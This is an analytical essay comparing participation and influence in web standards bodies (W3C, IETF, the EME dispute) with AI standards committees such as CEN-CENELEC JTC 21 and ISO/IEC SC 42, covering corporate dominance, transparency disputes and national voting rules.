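Xavier and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the W3C has no room for smaller players, and describe its work as largely separate projects. They sorted the 38 largest groups into five topics, based on which groups tended to attract the same organisations. The topics were core web technology, advertising and privacy; high-performance applications; digital credentials and connected devices; accessibility; and payments. Of the 266 organisations in these groups, 91% had more than half of their people on a single topic. A small organisation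 that cares about geographic data, for example, can join a group on that subject without having to compete with Google everywhere else.

This is a fair point about the W3C as a whole, but it would have been little help to EME's opponents. Core web technology and advertising, the topic where the large companies concentrate, attracted by far the most people. Credentials and connected devices attracted slightly more organisations but far fewer people. Smaller players therefore seem to have the most room to take part in areas that matter least to browser makers, and anyone who wants to change how browsers work has to deal with the big delegations. These don't get extra votes, but the researchers note that a larger team can make a position look more widely supported and has more people to defend it.

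### The IETF, which charges no membership fee

The IETF has no membership fee, so comparing it with the W3C is a rough test of whether the W3C's fee keeps people out. If the fee were the main obstacle, the IETF should draw people from many more places than the W3C does.

The IETF does somewhat better on Africa and Latin America, but the imbalance remains. In its 2025 figures, 40.6% of participants were from Europe, 35.9% from North America, 11.2% from Asia, 3.2% from Africa and 3.1% from Latin America. Men made up 80.6% and women 9.3%, and most of the rest gave no answer. Just over half of participants came from business, 22.2% from academia and 9.2% from civil society.

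These percentages come from a survey that the IETF sent to about 50,000 addresses on its mailing lists (IETF, 2026). Only about 3% responded, and they may not be typical. In the survey, women's share of regular participants rose from 5.42% in 2024 to 9.82% in 2025, which the IETF calls a meaningful sign of progress. Women who responded were also more likely than men to be newcomers. Both findings are encouraging, but such a large rise in one year may partly reflect who chose to answer.

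Silva, Silva and colleagues, in *Global Standards, Local Voices*, compiled the participant lists of nearly all the IETF's first 123 meetings. The United States and Canada accounted for 49.2% of attendees, Europe for 20.8%, Asia for 16.7%, Latin America and the Caribbean for 1.3%, and Africa for 0.9%. The researchers could not determine where another 10% came from. These totals go back to the 1980s, so they understate Asia's current share, which has grown steadily.

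Taking part in the IETF still costs money. The cheapest standard week pass for its March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen cost $925 in person and $264 online, and in-person attendees also had to pay for travel. The IETF waives the online fee for many people. At its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, 397 of the 672 remote registrants (59%) used a waiver.

Travel money can make a large difference to attendance, as it did in Brazil. Silva and colleagues found that Brazilian attendance was highest while the Internet Society and Brazil's internet steering committee were each running a programme that paid for travel. In-person attendance peaked at 23 when the IETF met in nearby Buenos Aires, and two Brazilian universities set up rooms where dozens more could join remotely. At a later meeting in Montreal, the steering committee paid for 18 of the 25 Brazilians who took part. But most countries in the region have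 had fewer than five recorded participants in the IETF's whole history, even though people can now join online. Cheap access seems to help mainly where a local institution is willing to organise and pay.

Time is the larger obstacle. Regular participants in the IETF survey spent a median of six hours a week on its work, and at every level of involvement the most common obstacle was the time needed to read emails and documents. An employer can pay for those hours, and 63.65% of respondents were corporate employees. The IETF's rule is that people speak for themselves and not for their employers, but respondents were sceptical that they do, and for the fourth year in a row gave that statement the lowest score of any about the IETF's working groups.

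Some people who can afford to take part may still leave because of how others treat them. Cath (2026) observed the IETF as an ethnographer and concluded in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* that the organization's confrontational working style puts women and non-commercial participants at a disadvantage, even though no rule excludes them.

The writer Shelley Powers made a similar complaint about the W3C's HTML Working Group, which later took up EME. In Creative Bloq's *Call for greater diversity in web industry*, Powers described patronising emails from the group's leaders and members, and said that one woman had largely withdrawn after years of work on accessibility. Powers also blamed the browser companies for sending so few women. Molly Holzschlag, another web specialist in the article, had met relatively few such problems herself but knew women who had. Neither account shows how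 many people left for this reason, but both suggest that abolishing fees would not close the whole gap.

The comparison with the IETF is therefore evidence against the fee being the main cause of the regional gap. It is less useful for judging whether the fee explains the large companies' share. Business had a smaller share at the IETF than large enterprises alone had at the W3C, as we would expect if the W3C's fee kept smaller organisations out. However, the IETF figure comes from a survey of individuals and the W3C figure from membership records, so the difference may have other causes.

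### What the W3C changed after the EME dispute

When Berners-Lee approved EME in 2017, he could overrule every formal objection on his own. The W3C has since given that power to a committee.

The W3C also changed its legal form at the start of 2023, when it became an independent non-profit organisation in the United States (W3C, 2023). Host institutions had managed it since its early days. Members' nominees hold most of the seats on its new board, and it must publish its bylaws and have its accounts audited each year. It kept its fees and its consensus process.

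Later in 2023, members approved a rulebook that removed the Director's role in decisions. Berners-Lee became Emeritus Director and an honorary member of the board. A W3C Council, made up of the Advisory Board, the TAG and the chief executive, now rules on formal objections. The W3C had tested the arrangement for a couple of years beforehand.

Based on the June 2026 figures, the Advisory Board and the TAG would bring 22 people to a Council: six from North America, nine from Europe and seven from Asia-Pacific. Five are women. All 22 serve as individuals, and the W3C (2026) expects them to seek the best solution for the web, not for any one company. The regional balance of the elected bodies therefore matters more than in 2017, when they had no such power over EME.

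Under the W3C's guidance, staff first try to settle an objection. If they fail, they write a report on both sides' arguments, and the Council tries to reach consensus among its members and votes if it can't. It must publish its reasons and the names of those who took part. The guidance says that objections often come from people whose views are "under-represented where the decision is taken", and that the Council should consider them. But objectors must supply the arguments and evidence themselves. The W3C defends this requirement on grounds of speed, consistency and workload, but the requirement favours objectors who can pay someone to prepare their case.

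Objectors have rarely won in the ten completed cases that the W3C lists under the new rules. The Council overruled the objections in five and upheld one, against a plan to declare obsolete a standard for making phones vibrate. In three others, it adopted the staff's recommendation through a shortcut that requires unanimous agreement, and it left the remaining case to the chief executive. The staff may already have settled the objections that were easiest to accommodate, so this record doesn't prove that the Council is biased against objectors.

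Few members take an interest in how these bodies work. In November 2023, the W3C enlarged the TAG from six elected seats to eight, which also made future Councils larger. xueyuan (2023), a member of the W3C's staff, told the membership that 29 members had voted for the change and one had formally objected. The W3C had more than 400 members at the time. Even the EME ballot had a higher turnout, with 185 members taking part.

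None of these reforms makes it cheaper or easier to join a working group. The W3C does have a sponsor-backed fund that helps people from under-represented groups attend its annual conference. It supported two people in 2018, between two and eight a year until 2024, and 26 in 2025.

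## The view that the same imbalance will carry over to AI

People who expect AI committees to repeat the web's imbalance point to the work involved. Participants must read long drafts, learn the procedure and attend meetings for years, which takes about as much time for a standard on risk management as for one on video playback. A company that will have to follow the standard has good reason to pay an employee to do this work. A trade union or a patients' group may care just as much about the outcome but has to find outside funding. Companies can therefore end up with most of the seats even if nobody excludes these groups.

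Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* makes a detailed case for this view. The Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published it in January 2025 after investigating JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. It counted the committee's members as best it could and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. Several spoke anonymously, so readers can't check their accounts. Critics of the process were also probably more willing to talk than people who were happy with it.

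### How companies gain influence in a committee

An expert who wants to join JTC 21 usually has to join a national standards body first, pay its membership fee and ask for a place in the national delegation. Experts also tend to pay for their own travel and hotels. These sums are small for a multinational, and even for a charity they may matter less than the time the work takes, as the IETF's experience suggests. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in standards bodies, said that collecting feedback while also taking part in meetings is a full-time job. Another participant, from a non-profit, told the Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the committee's documents. Some of the other participants had been doing this work for twenty years.

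Companies also have more of the expertise that committees traditionally look for, but the AI Act requires other expertise too. Earlier harmonised standards mostly covered the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by the Observatory, say the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Someone therefore has to decide, for example, how much bias in a hiring system is acceptable. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to make such decisions. A discrimination lawyer would know more about the question than most engineers, but would first have to learn how a standards committee works.

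Participants who submit a draft have a further advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that the work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on testing for bias can submit that policy. If the group adopts something close to it, the company barely has to change its practices, while everyone else spends the following meetings proposing amendments to the company's text. A charity that can spare five hours a week may be able to comment on a draft, but it will rarely have its own to submit.

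JTC 21 often borrowed from SC 42, the international AI committee. More than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. The Observatory found named editors for seven of those texts, and six of the editors represented companies. One text, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. A Microsoft employee edited it at SC 42 and also became JTC 21's editor on the subject. An expert who sat on both committees recalled "a big push" from large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

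Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. They also disliked the international definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits. The expert said nobody at SC 42 had challenged that definition before. The argument delayed the work for more than a year, until participants agreed to go through the text line by line. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. Leading the drafting at SC 42 gave the companies an early advantage, but a conflict with EU law stopped them from determining the final text.

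A multinational with branches in several countries can also join the standards body in each of them, and so reach JTC 21 through several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company. Another interviewee heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then learned that they all had the same line manager. A chair looking for consensus could easily mistake this for wide agreement. At the W3C, public records at least show which organisation each person represents.

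Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, so Microsoft couldn't simply dictate Ireland's position. But people in these posts usually have time to do much of the committee's work, and their colleagues tend to listen to them.

Consultants can hide a company's involvement altogether. Some interviewees said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in the national bodies of countries where the companies have no office. At a JTC 21 meeting, participants learn only a speaker's name and country, and consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee. The Observatory couldn't establish which clients they represented, if any, so the claim about consultants is the least well-supported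 part of its account.

### Counting JTC 21's members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat didn't answer when the Observatory asked for one, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name. It counted people who mentioned JTC 21 on their own profiles and people whom others clearly described as taking part. It found a few more names in conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143.

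| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. The last row is the remainder, probably mostly public officials and standards body staff.

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, which is as many representatives as all of civil society had. The American companies were a handful of firms, including Microsoft and IBM with four people each and Amazon with two, while most European companies had only one. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

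These figures support only part of the claim that the web's gaps recur. Companies had the majority here too, though at the W3C large enterprises alone had 69% of the representatives in its groups. The American share was far below the W3C's two-thirds, as one would expect of a European committee. The study did not report gender. It therefore provides evidence about corporate influence, but little evidence about whether women or people from poorer countries are missing from AI standards work.

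The Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership, but saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to appear on it. There do seem to be reasons to expect a difference. A consultant looking for clients has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on JTC 21. On the other hand, a company that wanted to keep its role quiet could ask its staff not to mention it.

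The Observatory's list has 143 people, but the Commission told the Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. Suppose there were exactly 200, including everyone on the list. The share working for companies or consultancies, which is 55% on the list, would be 39% if none of the other 57 did and about 68% if all of them did. Civil society's share could be anywhere from 6.5% to 35%. The true figures are unlikely to be at either extreme, but the method can't prove that industry had a majority.

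The national committees that decide how each country votes are better evidence, because some of them publish who takes part and so the counts don't depend on LinkedIn. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and there were more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. In the British committee, industry had over half of the 89 members and civil society had two. In the French committee, industry again had more than half and civil society had 4%. These counts agree quite well with the Observatory's.

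All of these figures count members, but far fewer people do the work. An officer in one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If most of those five work for large companies, the membership figures understate corporate influence. But the few civil society representatives on JTC 21 were also very active in its working groups and believed they were making a difference. Outsiders cannot count who wrote what in JTC 21, as Gupta did for EME, because all its ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

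### The Commission's replies

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The Commission later added that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part.

This is a good argument about test methods. Engineers who build AI systems know which measurements are practical, and a standard can't protect people if nobody can follow it. It's a much weaker argument about how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Companies have no special knowledge of that, and they save money if the standard is lenient.

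The Commission also said that experts from civil society were "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible. A 2004 study of ISO standards, which the Observatory cites, found that non-governmental organisations made up 3% of participants, a third of their share in the JTC 21 sample. But a committee on toy safety has less need of equality lawyers than JTC 21 does, so having more civil society experts than such committees doesn't show that JTC 21 has enough.

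The posts these groups hold are a better point in the Commission's favour. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. As convenor, it judges whether the group has reached consensus. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, which it proposed with Small Business Standards. EU grants help pay for this work.

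By February 2026 the Commission had a new figure that seemed to contradict its earlier admission. It said a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group sent to JTC 21's experts in March 2025 showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the response rate or define "independents".

The result could depend on the definition used. Academics, civil society and the 29 unclassified people make up 45% of the Observatory's sample. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independents, the total would be 62%. The Observatory and the Commission could therefore have reported opposite majorities for much the same committee. The questionnaire may also have attracted more answers from people who care about inclusiveness. Outsiders can't check either explanation because CEN and CENELEC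 keep the results on an internal platform.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups. The public could then see the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and consultants would have to name their clients.

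The complaint relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail, and in 2024 it confirmed that these standards form part of EU law. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The letter contained 13 questions for the Commission and a request for a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

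The Commission replied that it had no such list. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that a harmonised standard has legal effect only once the EU's Official Journal refers to it, so drafts and minutes aren't yet law and the public has no automatic right to see them. It said publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It added that the rules for expert groups would not suit a standards committee, because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which nobody from a company that provides AI systems could do.

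That last argument applies to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them. A Microsoft engineer could keep a seat on JTC 21 while a public list named Microsoft as their employer. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Commission's reply corrected one detail. The Observatory had quoted the committee's code of conduct as if it barred participants from ever revealing who else took part. The full rule covers only their use of information not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Participants may read it more strictly in practice. One told the Observatory that the rules were so broad that they forbade even discussing who was on the committee.

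In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again, saying that important issues remained over agendas, minutes and membership, and that the Court had never ruled on access to such documents (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed their standards properly before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

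The Observatory lost its case against the Commission but received some support on secrecy. The decision doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, not the committee's. EU legislators may now take up openness. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal that would replace the EU's main law on standards and add requirements on transparency and inclusivity.

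### Delays and the new timetable

JTC 21 is running late, which probably makes the imbalance worse. Another year of meetings costs a large company part of a salary, but it may use up the time of a small organisation's only expert. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof.

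The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. ETUC's December newsletter reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start of the rules for high-risk AI depend on whether support such as harmonised standards was available. The proposal would have given any company that disliked the rules a reason to welcome slow drafting. The final amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

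The Commission's role has grown as the committee has fallen behind. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers at JTC 21. They explain the law and point out problems early, but don't draft the standards. In February 2026 the Commission said it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Any guidance would move some of the writing from the committee to Commission officials. Companies could still lobby those officials, but joining the committee through seven subsidiaries would not help them shape the guidance.

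### High-risk uses and frontier models

The biggest problem with using JTC 21 as evidence is that it doesn't write safety rules for frontier models. The Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, such as those that employers, schools and courts use to make decisions about people. The Observatory quotes an estimate that these make up 10 to 15% of all AI systems. If a company built a tool for screening job applicants on top of a frontier model, JTC 21's standards would apply to the tool, but they would not limit how much the underlying model may help someone make a biological weapon.

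The EU covers that kind of danger in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that follow the Code write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they manage the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the Code's commitments, which requires a company to make particular people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking these risks, and to give them enough money, staff and computing power. This is much closer to a frontier safety standard than anything JTC 21 is writing.

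The Observatory thought the drafting of the Code was at least as friendly to industry. Companies that provide general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, closed to other participants. But the Commission gave them this advantage when it designed the process, and could have designed it differently. At JTC 21, companies gained their advantage by outlasting charities through years of meetings and by joining several national delegations.

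Access was also wider in some respects. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the Code, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics, so companies didn't hold the editors' posts as they often had at SC 42. The Observatory still expected the model providers to do most of the work, but this was a prediction about the final text, made while the Code was being drafted.

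The argument from cost and staffing could still apply to frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi, whose interviewee contrasted 80 hours a week with five, were specifically studying standards for frontier models. Expertise may be an even bigger obstacle there, since proposing a test for dangerous capabilities requires access to a powerful model and the computing power to run it. Most people outside the companies have these only if a company or a government provides them. But the JTC 21 figures don't show how much this matters. Comparing the 430 submissions with the finished Code and counting whose suggestions were included could show more.

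## The view that national voting and public funding break the comparison

People who reject the comparison with the web point first to who votes. Companies may supply most of JTC 21's experts, but countries cast the votes, both in that European committee and in SC 42, its international counterpart. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, the four organisations with the most people in the W3C's groups, each have a vote at the W3C. At SC 42 they would have to share one American vote with every other company, university and charity in the United States, and that vote would count the same as Rwanda's. Critics of the comparison add that ISO needs a large majority to approve a standard, and that public money pays for some participants who would otherwise stay away.

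### One vote per country

SC 42 has grown quickly. ISO listed 31 voting members in December 2020, and Roberts and Ziosi later counted 45. The table sorts a recent list of 41, so it may leave out a few newer members.

| Region | Voting members of SC 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 20: Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Russia, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 49% |
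| Asia and the Middle East | 12: Azerbaijan, China, India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Turkey | 29% |
| Africa | 5: Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda, Zimbabwe | 12% |
| North America | 2: Canada, United States | 5% |
| South America | 1: Ecuador | 2% |
| Oceania | 1: Australia | 2% |

SC 42 looks very different from the W3C, where American organisations supply about two-thirds of the people in the groups. Africa has five votes on SC 42, whereas neither Gupta nor Halpin found any Africans in the EME debate. But one vote per country does not represent people equally, since Malta's vote counts as much as India's. National voting also replaces the American majority with a near-majority for Europe, which has about half the votes and less than a tenth of the world's population.

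The rules also make it harder to ignore a ballot. The current directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) require a voting member to vote on every proposal and draft. A member that misses one gets a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer. The W3C had no such rule for its EME ballot, in which some 290 members took no part. However, an abstention satisfies the ISO rule, so a country with no AI experts can keep its vote by abstaining every time.

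Starting a project is also harder at SC 42 than at the W3C. Microsoft, Google and Netflix got EME onto the W3C's agenda with the approval of one working group's chair. At SC 42, a new standard needs the support of two-thirds of the members that vote, and at least five of the supporting countries have to nominate experts to work on it. A company with support in only one country could not meet those requirements, though a multinational with staff in five delegations probably could.

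### Joining, paying and reading the drafts

The next table adds the NIST AI Consortium, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that advises the US standards agency. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium.

| Body | Who may join | Who votes | What it costs | Who pays for public-interest participants | Are drafts public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C | Organisations, plus invited experts | Member organisations | Annual fee, from $1,905 to €59,500 in W3C's examples | Mostly their own organisations | Yes |
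| SC 42 | Experts appointed by national bodies or partner organisations | National bodies | Depends on the country | Their own organisations or governments | Working documents require an account |
| JTC 21 (CEN-CENELEC) | Experts appointed by national bodies, plus partner organisations | National bodies | Usually a national membership fee, plus travel | EU grants help some groups | No |
| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations that sign a research agreement with NIST | Nobody; NIST decides what to publish | Mainly staff time | Their own organisations | NIST puts many of its drafts out for comment |

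The W3C has the clearest price and the most open drafts. A small Indian company can look up its fee and read a working group's archive before paying anything. To join SC 42, the same company has to persuade the Bureau of Indian Standards to nominate one of the company's staff. This route may cost less, but access depends on how the Bureau runs its committee. National bodies are supposed to take account of "all relevant interests at their national level", but a country can interpret that duty loosely. The British committee on AI, for example, has only two civil society members.

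The argument from national voting applies least well to the NIST consortium, which was designed as an American body and holds no ballot that a small country or small organisation could win.

### The EME ballot under ISO's rules

An ISO draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The one-quarter limit also counts votes from countries outside the committee, since every national body can vote on the main draft and the final text. ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments.

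The W3C's members voted on EME by 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. ISO doesn't count abstentions, so 65.5% of the votes would have been in favour and 34.5% against. EME would have failed both of ISO's tests, because it was two votes short of two-thirds in favour and had 57 votes against it, when a limit of one quarter would allow 41.

This compares only thresholds. ISO's voters are countries and the W3C's are organisations. The W3C kept the EME votes secret, so nobody can regroup them by country. Under national voting, American companies and American digital rights groups would have had to settle on one position before the vote, and the larger side would probably have decided it.

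The rule on technical comments might also have let EME pass. Many of the objectors wanted a promise that companies would not sue researchers, which is a legal demand. If ISO had discarded 21 of the 57 votes against EME as non-technical, 36 of the remaining 144 votes would have been against, exactly a quarter, and EME would have passed. ISO could not have discarded them easily, because the committee's manager has to contact a country whose comments aren't clearly technical, and any dispute goes to the board that oversees all technical work. The rule is still awkward for frontier AI, where a country's real objection may be that a standard accepts too much risk. The country would have to express this as a technical comment, for example by proposing a lower threshold.

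After a failed ballot, the committee can revise the draft and vote again, ask for more comments, or turn the text into a Technical Specification, a less formal document for subjects still under development. A Technical Specification needs two-thirds of the committee's votes, but the rule that no more than a quarter of votes can be against doesn't apply. EME would still have fallen two votes short of two-thirds, so its opponents would have won another round of bargaining, perhaps over the covenant, which is more than they got at the W3C.

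ISO's time limit would also have helped EME's opponents. ISO cancels a project that hasn't reached its final ballot after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. EME took more than five years. Its supporters could have started again, but they would have needed a new vote.

The limit of a quarter lets a minority of countries block a standard. If all 41 members in the first table voted and nobody else did, 11 votes against would be enough. The 16 EU countries among them could block it alone, while the six African and South American members would need five allies. If 20 of the 41 abstained, six votes against would be enough, so a small group that always votes can have considerable influence when others have no opinion.

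### China's rise

The countries that lead international standards committees change over time, and China is the best evidence. If the same few countries always led, national committees would be a weak remedy. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (December 2024), from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, used two decades of annual reports and archived web pages to count who runs the committees at ISO and the IEC. It counted secretariats, which administer committees, and convenors, who lead working groups.

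| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| China's leadership posts at ISO | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) |
| ISO committees with China as a voting member | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) |
| China's secretariats at the IEC | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) |

By 2023 China held the third-largest share of ISO's leadership posts, having overtaken Japan, France and Britain within about three years. It was a voting member of more ISO committees than any major Western country. At the IEC it still ranked sixth for secretariats, far behind Germany with 38 and the United States with 27.

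These numbers cover every subject from shipping containers to food, and a post is only a rough measure of influence. The Centre cites a US government-commissioned study in which American companies saw little increase in China's effective influence at ISO and the IEC despite its greater activity. It also found that China still had fewer posts than expected from its patents and scientific papers, while European countries had more.

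The newest figures for AI show the same pattern. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from a European project that follows standards work in China, reports over 100 Chinese experts registered in SC 42. Chinese experts convened two of its five main working groups, on data and computational methods. An American still convened the data group in November 2024. Chinese experts had also led six published standards, including one on keeping automated AI systems controllable, and were leading five more. One of those five is guidance on the risks of generative AI, probably the closest SC 42 has come to frontier safety.

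Chinese organisations supply 8% of the representatives in the W3C's groups, so the national gap on the web differs from the one at SC 42, where an American company can't assume that it will write the first draft.

Most other countries have not made gains like China's, however. OECD members, mostly wealthy democracies, still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. The share held by countries other than China and the OECD members rose from 1% in 1998 to 4.5%, and had stayed around that level for a decade. At the IEC, these countries' share of secretariats fell from 2% to 1% between 2012 and 2024. India, the world's most populous country, had 24 leadership posts at ISO in 2024 and none at the IEC.

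China's role can grow without the role of companies shrinking. At the meeting SESEC attended in December 2025, the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on generative AI risks came from Alibaba Cloud. They were also contributing to the international guidance and had borrowed its framework for the Chinese text. They expected to rewrite the detailed specifications for China, and many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish before ISO did. Alibaba is therefore working on the subject at both the national and international levels, as Microsoft did with AI management systems.

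### A vote is not a drafter

The strongest objection to the argument from national voting is that countries vote on a text only after a working group has usually spent a year or more on it. Whoever proposed the standard nominates the project's leader and is expected to provide a first draft, or at least an outline. The working group then decides by consensus, so Rwanda's equal vote doesn't help it there unless it has sent someone.

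Countries can comment on the drafts that follow. But a country can't vote yes on condition that the committee makes a change, and nobody can change the technical content once the final ballot begins. If a country has no experts and dislikes one clause, it must either accept the clause or reject years of work.

Between the drafting and the ballot, the committee's leaders decide whether there is consensus and which interests are important enough for their opposition to matter. ISO/IEC give this responsibility "entirely" to the leadership, although a country can appeal. At SC 42, the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat and nominates the chair. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired the committee since it began and will do so until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The leaders still make these judgements despite some sensible protections: the chair has no vote, has to set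 aside any national position and needs the approval of two-thirds of the parent committee's voting members.

The lists of officers and editors that ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, has published show how far votes and work can diverge.

| Region | Votes (41) | Officers' posts, November 2024 (17) | Projects by editor's country, October 2020 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 20 | 7 | 8 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 12 | 4 | 3 |
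| Africa | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| North America | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| South America | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 0 |

North America has 5% of the votes but nearly a quarter of the posts, while Africa has 12% of the votes and only one post. The figures for editors are out of date, as China's five current projects show, and cover only the editors whom SC 42 reappointed that month. They do suggest that editing can be concentrated in a few countries even when Americans don't do most of it, since editors from Britain, Germany and France had eight of the eleven projects.

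Paul Cotton, whom Canada nominated, was the convenor of SC 42's group on foundational standards in 2024. He is apparently the same Paul Cotton who, while at Microsoft, chaired the W3C group that took up EME.

The Rwanda Standards Board's *List of EACS/TCs with Liaison committee* shows Rwanda as a voting member of 28 ISO committees, compared with 763 for China. No Rwandan appears among SC 42's officers or on the 2020 list of editors. When the parent committee met in São Paulo in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 voting members. Only two were African, Nigeria and South Africa, and neither is among the five African countries that vote in SC 42. ISO encourages "twinning", in which an experienced national body helps a newer one build its skills, but a partner's help does not replace several engineers with time to spare.

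### India's registered experts

India has far more engineers than Rwanda, and its national committee has been unusually open about what its experts do. In 2024 it reviewed everyone it had registered, or was considering registering, in SC 42's groups. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* has 86 entries for about 40 people, many of whom belonged to several groups. For 33 entries (38%), the Bureau noted no further response and proposed removing the person from the group unless they replied by 16 August and began to contribute.

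A membership count would have included most of these people. Some had worked on a standard since finished, and others had volunteered for a project and then become inactive. A few entries were for people active elsewhere in SC 42, so the share of inactive people was probably lower than 38%. The work still depended heavily on a handful of volunteers. One, C. Anantaram, was registered in six groups in a personal capacity and contributing to most of them.

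The list also gives some indication of the gender balance in AI standards work, which is rare. Four people have the title Ms and about twenty have the title Mr. The rest are doctors, whose titles don't indicate gender, but men were in the majority unless most of the doctors were women.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of LITD 30, Stages of development of standard* reviews SC 42's work project by project. Of the first 39 items, 15 had an Indian editor or someone the Bureau described as contributing. The overview names no Indian volunteer for the guidance on generative AI risks, the project that China now leads. On functional safety, which covers AI in systems that prevent accidents, the one registered expert had given no update, and three other volunteers were not yet members of the Indian committee or the working group. The obstacle for those three seems to have been admission in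 India rather than anything at ISO.

India did much better on projects it had proposed itself. There were at least five, including one on removing personal details from training data and one on checking that AI systems work as intended, to which seven Indian experts were contributing. A country that proposes a standard chooses the project's likely leader and gives its own engineers a reason to attend, so India's experience supports the idea that a determined country can join the drafting.

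But the editors of India's five proposals included an employee of Intel's Indian branch and an employee of the Indian branch of ABB, a Swiss engineering group. Both would count as Indian in a table of editors by country, but not in one by company headquarters. The United States Studies Centre reached a similar conclusion about its own figures and suggested that data on experts' employers would be just as valuable as data on their countries.

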